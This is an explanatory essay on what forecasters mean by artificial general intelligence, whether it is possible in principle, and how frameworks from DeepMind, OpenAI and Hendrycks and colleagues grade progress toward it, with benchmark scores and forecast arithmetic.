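# Whether and when highly capable general AI can be built

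## What do forecasters mean by general AI, and what exactly are they dating?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual tasks. Several large companies aim to build it, and researchers, investors and governments want to know whether and when it will arrive. Published forecasts range from 2026 to the next century. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but a good part comes from forecasters using the term "AGI" for different things.

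Two statements from 2026 show why it matters what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a standing panel of AI experts when AGI would arrive, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050. The panel had a demanding written test for AGI, while Brockman was using none.

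### Narrow systems, general systems and how developers train them

A narrow AI system does one kind of job, while a general system can apply knowledge and reasoning from one field to another. A chess engine, for example, can beat any human player but cannot draft a letter. Generality is also different from skill. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (the programs behind chatbots) were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with those early models because they were general. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since long before it was fashionable, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

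Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races, but almost nobody noticed. He meant AI that could be used in industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI with the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial, and the researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel explains that they passed over "strong AI" because it implied that everyone else's work was "weak", and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He also concedes that "general" is a poor fit, since every real system will be better at some problems than others.

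Most of today's candidates are built around language models. A language model is a neural network, meaning a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on a vast body of text by having it predict each next word and adjusting the numbers so that the correct word becomes slightly more probable. The total number of calculations this takes is called the training compute. Predicting words well in a physics textbook or a court judgment requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, which is why this training produces a broad range of abilities.

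After learning to predict text, a model is usually trained further with reinforcement learning. It attempts a task and receives a score, for example from a person or from a program that tests its code. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Predicting text teaches a model to continue what people have written, but reinforcement learning can push it towards methods nobody wrote down, most easily in areas such as code and mathematics, where scoring is reliable and takes few resources.

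An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser and run in a loop, in which it acts, reads the result and picks its next action until the job is done. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions and measures whether it can work out the rules and the goal. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% when the set-up let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% when the set-up did not, according to Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The benchmark's makers say even a top score does not prove AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world.

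### Five definitions

In its charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Surveys of AI researchers use two other terms, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. The standard wording for these comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The term "transformative AI" goes back to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the term's history. The fifth definition is the expert panel's.

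| Term | What it takes | Does physical work count? | Cost condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Highly autonomous systems do better than people at most economically valuable work | Not stated | None |
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better than human workers | Yes, on a plain reading | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labour | Unaided machines could do every occupation better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
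| Transformative AI | AI changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Only through its effects | None |
| AGI (2026 expert panel) | One commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | No | At most five times the cost of human labour |

OpenAI's definition is the loosest, because "most" could refer to hours, wages or the number of different tasks, which would give different answers. The company's leaders have lately put little weight on the term. Brockman described AGI at the Astra briefing as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to *GPT-6 Astra* in the Hindustan Times, the chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived.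 The AGI Society, a research association, responded with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116. The two milestones seem almost identical, since it is hard to see which occupation would be left if machines could do every task. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ, but they point to differences in how they asked. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed, and only the full automation question first had them think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers in turn.

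Even specialists mix these up. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but survey respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The meaning of "HLMI" has also changed. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can do most professions about as well as a typical person, a far lower bar than doing every task. Other definitions grade AI by levels, or compare it with the best human experts instead of ordinary professionals.

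Both survey terms refer to "machines" in the plural, so many narrow devices that together covered all human work would satisfy the wording even if none of them were general. The panel's test, by contrast, requires a single system.

### One imagined system, five verdicts

Suppose a company has a system that writes software and proves theorems better than nearly anyone, does other written desk work decently, and costs less than the people it would replace. It has no body and learns poorly on the job. After six months at a firm, it has little more information about the clients and the unwritten rules than it had on the first day, unless someone writes everything down for it.

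This system does not qualify as HLMI, because it cannot wire a house. It does not amount to full automation of labour either, for a similar reason. But that definition requires only that machines *could be built* for every occupation, so if the system's engineering work made capable robots feasible, the world might meet the definition even though the system itself does no manual work.

Under the panel's test, the system's weak learning probably disqualifies it, though its lack of a body does not. It may well pass in programming. But in management, social work or law, much of what a good professional does depends on what she has learned about particular people and cases. If more than a tenth of the tasks in even one such occupation depend on that knowledge, the system fails. The test is stricter than its 90% figure suggests because the system must reach that figure in *every* mainly non-physical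 occupation.

Whether the system meets OpenAI's definition depends on how the definition is read. Someone who counts all paid work, including nursing and construction, would say it does not, while someone who counts only computer work and lets a person brief the system each morning might say it does. The words "highly autonomous" make that second reading hard to justify.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effect on the economy, so testing the system can't establish whether it qualifies. The system qualifies, even without a body, if its code and theorems speed up research enough to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters often put a number on this, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The same system doesn't qualify if firms only use it as a cheap programmer. Two people could agree on everything the system can do and still disagree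 about whether AGI exists.

### Three events that one date can refer to

Even forecasters who agree on a definition of general AI may be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three. First, a system with the capability exists somewhere, most likely inside the company that built it. Later, people use it widely in products and everyday work. Later still, its effects show up in productivity, employment or the balance of power between countries. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first event and economists the last, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

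Electricity shows how long the gaps can be. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. At first, owners tended to replace the steam engine with one large electric motor and leave the rest of the building alone. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings, new habits and a lot of money.

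Software may spread faster. A company can offer a new model to customers around the world on the day it is ready, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But that figure measures how many people tried a chatbot, which is more like buying an electric motor than redesigning a factory around it. A better reason to doubt the electrical precedent, also raised by Sarma and colleagues, is that sufficiently capable AI could help with its own adoption by doing the kind of redesign that slowed factories down. Nobody has seen that happen at scale, so any estimate of the gap's length is also a forecast.

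The gap between the first two events is already visible. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Outside experts had not yet scrutinised the proof when the AGI Society described it. OpenAI had only just released GPT-6 Astra to the public, but it said a more capable internal model had produced the proof. The company said it then used Astra to formalise and verify the proof.

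The five definitions fall at different points along this sequence. HLMI and full automation of labour correspond to the first event, since both are defined by what is feasible. Transformative AI corresponds to the third. The panel's test requires a system that is on sale, so it falls somewhere between the first and the second. The panel's question adds a further delay because it is about when more than half of the panellists will *agree* that AGI exists.

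### How to read a forecast

A median forecast of 2050 means that the forecaster gives a 50% chance of the event by the end of that year. It does not mean that 2050 is the most likely year, and an arrival in 2040 would not prove the forecast wrong. The range around the median often matters more than the median itself. The panel's experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so they put half of the probability in the 26 years between those dates.

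Those figures also have a condition attached, which is easy to lose in a headline. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100 at all, and the dates apply only if it does. To get the plain chance by a given year, multiply:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

So the year in which these experts would give even odds, without any conditions, is somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This range is approximate because it comes from multiplying the medians of their answers, which doesn't give exactly the same result as multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the median.

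Surveys also differ in how they combine people's answers. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to them (a gamma distribution, a standard shape for waiting times), and averaged the curves. The year in which the average curve crosses 50% need not match anybody's view, and the curve's width reflects both each person's uncertainty and disagreement between people. A gamma curve also climbs to 100% eventually, so someone who thinks HLMI may be impossible is treated as expecting it very late. The wording of the question matters too. People who gave a probability for a fixed year implied a median wait twice as long as people who gave a year for a fixed probability.

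Finally, many forecasts assume that nothing disrupts progress. The HLMI question asks respondents to suppose that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical improvement continue. A date given on this assumption reflects how hard the problem is, and it should be earlier than a prediction of what will actually happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 if development is not disrupted, and a 30% chance that a war, a ban or a collapse in funding delays it past 2040. Her overall probability of AGI by 2040 is then 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%. The panel's question, as published, does not include this assumption, so its 80% has to account for wars, bans, lost funding and the chance that the technology stalls.

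## Is general AI possible in principle?

Any predicted date for general AI presupposes that it is possible. The main argument for this is that human brains produce general intelligence, brains are physical, and other physical systems can imitate what a physical process does or match it by other means.

### The argument from the brain

The first step seems sound, since most definitions of AGI use human workers as their standard. But a lawyer's abilities depend on her body, her language and some twenty-five years of teaching by other people, as well as on her brain. Bodies and teaching are physical too, so they add to what a machine would need but don't make general AI impossible.

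The evidence for the second step is that physical changes to the brain change thought. Anaesthetics suspend it, and damage to particular regions removes particular abilities, such as speech. Dualists, who believe the mind is something beyond the physical, can reply that the brain is only the mind's instrument. They then have to explain where the mind acts on neurons, and neuroscientists have found no such place.

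Most of the dispute is about the third step. One way to take that step is whole-brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. The philosopher David Chalmers defends this route in *The Singularity* (2010). *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* lists his premises: the human brain is a machine, we will be able to emulate it "before long", and an emulation would be AI. The second premise is a loose forecast, since Chalmers counts anything within centuries as "before long". To show that general AI is possible in principle, the argument needs only a weaker second premise, that somebody could emulate a brain.

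If a brain emulation reproduces how each neuron affects the next, it should send the same signals to the muscles as the original brain would, whether or not it is conscious. Critics doubt that it would be conscious, but this matters to whether general AI is possible only if intelligent behaviour depends on consciousness in some way that the emulation leaves out.

Another worry is that brains vary continuously while digital computers work in discrete steps. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered this by comparing a digital computer with a differential analyser, a machine that computed with continuously turning shafts. The analyser gives a slightly different answer each time it computes π. A digital computer can't predict which answer will come up, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14 and so on with suitable probabilities, and an observer would struggle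 to tell the two machines apart.

The other way is to match the brain's abilities with a different design, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Language models are an example of this approach. Turing's test suits it because it measures only whether an interrogator exchanging typed messages can tell the machine from a person. A good enough copy of the brain would have the brain's abilities, but a new design has no such guarantee, so somebody has to find one that works.

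Evolution produced general intelligence without any foresight, which suggests that the search for a design isn't hopeless. *Computation complexity of AGI design* disputes this inference, arguing that the search may be intractable and that evolution may have succeeded by an enormous fluke. Only planets where the fluke happened would have observers, so our existence would be little evidence about the odds. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds such a fluke so implausible that he would sooner doubt P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most claims of intractability rest on that conjecture. But P ≠ NP may be true even if evolution didn't need a fluke, because intractability concerns how fast the effort grows as problems get larger, whereas evolution solved one problem of a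 fixed size and had a planet and billions of years to do it. The fluke argument also doesn't apply to brain emulation, because copying a brain doesn't require repeating the search.

### How much computation a brain's work might take

The possibility of general AI would matter little if the machine had to be impractically large. In a 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power required in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), meaning basic arithmetic steps per second on numbers with a decimal point. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, they estimated 10^18 FLOP/s for a model of neurons firing, 10^22 for one that also follows the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10^25 for one that includes their chemistry. The estimates span a factor of ten million because it isn't known how much detail an emulation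 needs.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked instead how much computation would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. The estimate he trusts most starts from the brain's mechanisms. There are roughly 10^14 to 10^15 connections between neurons, each carrying between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal:

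- low end: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
- high end: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. He bases the upper figure partly on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Because the brain runs on very little power, that minimum limits how much computing that erases bits it can do.

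Carlsmith asks readers to treat these numbers with caution because he is a philosopher by training, neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter, and he suspects that the experts he consulted leaned towards low figures. FLOP/s also does not measure memory or how fast data moves around a machine. Still, when he wrote, a $10,000 chip could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s and the Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10^17, so arithmetic speed seems unlikely to be an obstacle in principle.

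### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The oldest technical objection comes from logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true arithmetical statement that it cannot prove. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this to argue that no computer could match a human mathematician, and the physicist Roger Penrose later did the same. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to some formal system F. Then F cannot prove a certain statement G. But, they argued, she can see that F is sound, and therefore that G is true. So she can do something that F can't, and the same reasoning applies to any other proposed system.

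The argument's weak point is its premise that the mathematician can see that F is sound. Gödel's theorem shows her only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent, but a complete description of her own reasoning would be a program far too long and complicated for her to verify. *Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound calculation procedure". That would be true if they used an unsound procedure, or a sound one that nobody can verify. Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so the argument should concern their idealised reasoning, but he still has to show that anyone could know the idealised procedure to be sound.

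Few logicians accept the argument. Penrose also hypothesizes that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no ordinary computer can simulate. The hypothesis is coherent, but there is little evidence for it. Even if it were true, engineers might build machines that use the same physics.

### Skill, understanding and complexity

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts act from a practised, bodily familiarity with situations, and can't state rules for what they do because they follow none. AI programs of the time consisted of stated rules, so he expected them to stall outside well-defined domains, and they largely did. But this is an objection to one way of building AI. Turing had already distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from the laws of behaviour that describe how a person's body works. Someone can act without rules of conduct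 and still obey laws of behaviour. A language model's skills also come from training, not from rules that someone wrote down. Dreyfus later took neural networks more seriously, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it was built much like us. Experiments can test that doubt, which is much weaker than a claim that general AI is impossible.

John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, is about understanding rather than capability. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of it, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the whole system understands, even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing.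 Philosophers remain divided, but the thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. So even if Searle is right, a machine that understands nothing could still meet every definition of AGI in the previous section.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no computer will match the performance of human intelligence. They say this intelligence belongs to a complex system whose parts and interactions keep changing with their surroundings. In their view, mathematics has no adequate models of such systems, and a computer can run only mathematical models.

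This argument confuses predicting a system with doing what it does. Meteorologists can't predict next month's storms, but their simulations produce realistic storms, much as Turing's digital computer gave plausible values of π. A new employee can take over a colleague's job without being able to predict what the colleague would have done each day. Landgrebe and Smith's better argument is that a system that learns from past data may fail when the world changes in a way those data didn't suggest. People have the same problem, though often less severely. ARC-AGI-3 is one attempt to measure how much less, using unfamiliar games set in a much simpler world than the one Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

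### Learning without assumptions

The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists no-free-lunch theorems for learning and for optimisation. Roughly, they state that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose a learner has seen the labels of two out of three objects, each labelled 0 or 1. The third label could be either, so if all labellings count equally, any rule for guessing it is right half the time.

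The no-free-lunch theorems would make a general learner impossible only if "general" meant good at every conceivable problem, including the vast majority in which the past has no bearing on the future. Humans aren't general in that sense either. Real problems have structure, and a learner does well when its built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, suit that structure. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images. The theorems do rule out a learner with no biases, but no developer is trying to build one.

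### Is learning human behaviour intractable?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, offered a more ambitious proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that cognition is a form of computation, so they do not dispute that general AI is possible in principle. They claim that nobody can feasibly produce a human-like system by learning from data, with any present or future method.

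They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. Out of a set *B* of possible behaviours, people might show those in a smaller set *B_s*. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, for an algorithm *A* such that:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

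The left side is the probability that *A* does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. This is a very low bar. If people might do any of 5 things out of 1,000, random choice succeeds 0.5% of the time, and 0.51% could be enough. The engineer also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as the chance of success isn't negligible.

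Van Rooij and colleagues then prove that no efficient method can do this, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. They borrow a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples that pair a string with a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts the bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Work by Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that telling these cases apart is intractable. The proof goes as follows:

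1. Suppose that an efficient method M solves the engineer's problem.
2. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the bits as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

This would efficiently solve a problem that has no efficient solution, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that gets human behaviour wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks.

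Guerzhoy objects to step 2. In step 1, M only had to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in step 2 can follow any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from, including ones unlike anything a person has ever done. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail on these. Step 4 would then give wrong answers, and the contradiction would disappear. The proof works if M has to learn from *every* such distribution, but then it shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

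He also shows that if "human behaviour" is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same steps "prove" that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The steps would also "prove" that learning to sort pictures into dark and bright is intractable, though that task is trivial.

To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no inductive bias makes it learnable. One idea is to find a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, people with pen and paper can follow procedures that scramble their inputs so thoroughly that examples of the results reveal nothing about the method. But such a procedure may be easy to learn if the data include the intermediate steps or a textbook that explains it. If someone removes both, the task becomes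 hard for a reason that has little to do with human intelligence.

Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound because real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia. This doesn't answer the objection, because perfect data make the problem easier but arbitrary distributions make it harder. The objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, though, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, it does not show that human behaviour *is* learnable. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* (2026), Van Rooij repeats that no amount of training will bring AI systems to human-level cognition.

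Even a repaired proof would not settle whether AGI is possible, because it is about resemblance to people. Forecasters define AGI by the quality of a system's work, and a system could do good work in ways no person would. Reinforcement learning also uses information that Dr Ingenia lacks, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

### What a possibility argument cannot give

Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and they are right on this point. The argument from the brain would have been just as sound in 1850, when nobody could have built a computer, so it can't show when general AI will be built.

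Carlsmith's figures cover only the computation needed to run an existing system, and training one takes far more. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture, but its developers used about 10^19 to train it, a billion times as many. Forecasters who start from brain estimates therefore have to add assumptions about training, and their forecasts depend heavily on those assumptions.

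Emulation would require scans and models of a whole human brain, which nobody can yet make, and the other route requires a design that works. Guerzhoy sorted the arguments of language-model sceptics and found that a surprising number are about learnability. These sceptics accept that a computer could do the task and that a neural network could represent the solution, but argue that training would not find it from a feasible amount of data. Someone can believe this about today's methods and still accept every step of the argument from the brain.

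## What stages lie between narrow and general systems?

If general AI is possible but nobody knows whether current methods will produce it, forecasters need a way to measure a system's progress toward it. Several groups have divided this progress into stages, using different measures. Google DeepMind compares a system's work with that of skilled people, while OpenAI classifies systems by the kind of job they can do. A group led by Dan Hendrycks tests mental abilities one at a time, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers what a system would let its developer build next.

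### DeepMind's grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out the DeepMind scheme, best known as "Levels of AGI", in *Position*. They reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and concluded that a good one should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works or whether anyone has put it to use. Their grid combines performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it can do that well.

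| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
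| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. This standard is hard to apply consistently. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but most people aren't skilled at drawing. It might have rated lower if it had been compared with professional illustrators.

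A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high but below 100%. They also didn't build a test, so two people can use the grid and still disagree about whether a system has reached Competent AGI, the level Morris and colleagues think best fits most existing definitions of AGI.

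Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and propose several grades of it instead. This seems right, because much of the argument about current models is about their breadth. DeepMind wrote the grid and also builds the systems it rates, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of tests.

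Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. They do this because a more capable system can be given more autonomy, but that isn't always wise. For example, someone learning to drive needs a car that doesn't drive itself, however good self-driving cars become.

In March 2026, DeepMind researchers returned to the missing test in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary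 education. They would then report what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty.

To reach the 50th percentile here, a system has to beat half of a broad sample of adults, whereas on the 2023 grid it has to beat half of the people who have a particular skill. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three invented systems and have not published a profile of a real one. They say there are no good tests yet for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

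### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale of its own:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents, which can spend days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators, which can help to invent things.
5. Organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

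OpenAI placed itself at level one at the time, but close to level two. The scale is easy to understand, but it has no percentiles or published tests, and it reads more like a product plan than a measurement.

The levels also need not arrive in order. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind paper, reports that AI systems have moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The first is work for an agent, and the second is work for an innovator. Yet *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, describes GPT-6 Astra as effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. A company can apparently have an innovator in mathematics before it has an agent that it can leave alone with ordinary office work.

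### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results by grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

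| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
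| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

Ten of the thirty points gained came from images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Another thirteen came from mathematics and reasoning.

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn new information and retain it, such as a formatting rule that a team agreed on last week. Both models scored zero on it. A model that scored zero here and full marks everywhere else would have a total of 90%, so a system could look nearly complete even if it retained nothing from one day to the next. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a 90% score for speed would add nine points to the total even if memory were still at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

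*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the averaging, since strengths can make up for weaknesses. One alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain percentages and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0%, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. But if GPT-5 had earned a single point for memory storage, its geometric mean would be:

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 10 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) ≈ 49%

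The sum of the scores would have risen only from 57% to 58%. The ten separate scores are more useful than either total, because adding them makes a missing ability look minor and multiplying them makes a tiny improvement look enormous.

There seems to be no published score for a 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores in their table.

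### Uneven capability

GPT-5's scores are an example of uneven capability, or jaggedness, in which a system exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes jaggedness on a much smaller scale, where models answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. It cites a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. The consultants did better work on a range of realistic tasks. But on a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

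*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects cases in which larger models did worse than smaller ones on some benchmarks, and others in which extra reasoning steps lowered accuracy.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks show that success on one kind of test can be a poor guide to performance on another. The first two versions consist of static puzzles with worked examples, while ARC-AGI-3 has a system play an unfamiliar game. According to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on the first version, 61.3% on the second and 2.82% on the third. Anthropic's larger Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% on the third.

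An AI system can have advanced abilities while lacking more basic ones, so the stages between narrow and general systems have no fixed order. A person who can do calculus can usually remember yesterday, but an AI system that can do calculus may not. If one model is better at mathematics and another is better at remembering, ranking them requires deciding how much each ability counts.

How the scores from different domains are combined greatly affects how close GPT-5 appears to general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues add the scores up, which gives GPT-5 57%. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty doesn't match the generality of human intelligence, and a rule like that would exclude GPT-5, which scores zero in one domain. Morris and colleagues require good performance on most tasks. If 60% counted as a pass in each of the ten domains, GPT-5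 would pass five, just short of "most".

Uneven abilities also affect how far apart the later stages are. Current models are already superhuman at many tasks but lack generality, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks too. If AGI arrives when the last weak ability reaches human level, most others will be far above it by then. The time between AGI and superintelligence could therefore be short even if progress never speeds up.

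### Problems that seemed to need general intelligence

Researchers in the 1980s had a different reason to expect abilities to arrive together. Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for problems so hard that solving one would amount to solving all of artificial intelligence. She modelled it on "NP-complete", which describes a class of problems where a fast method for any one would yield fast methods for all the others. The usual examples of AI-complete problems were computer vision and language understanding.

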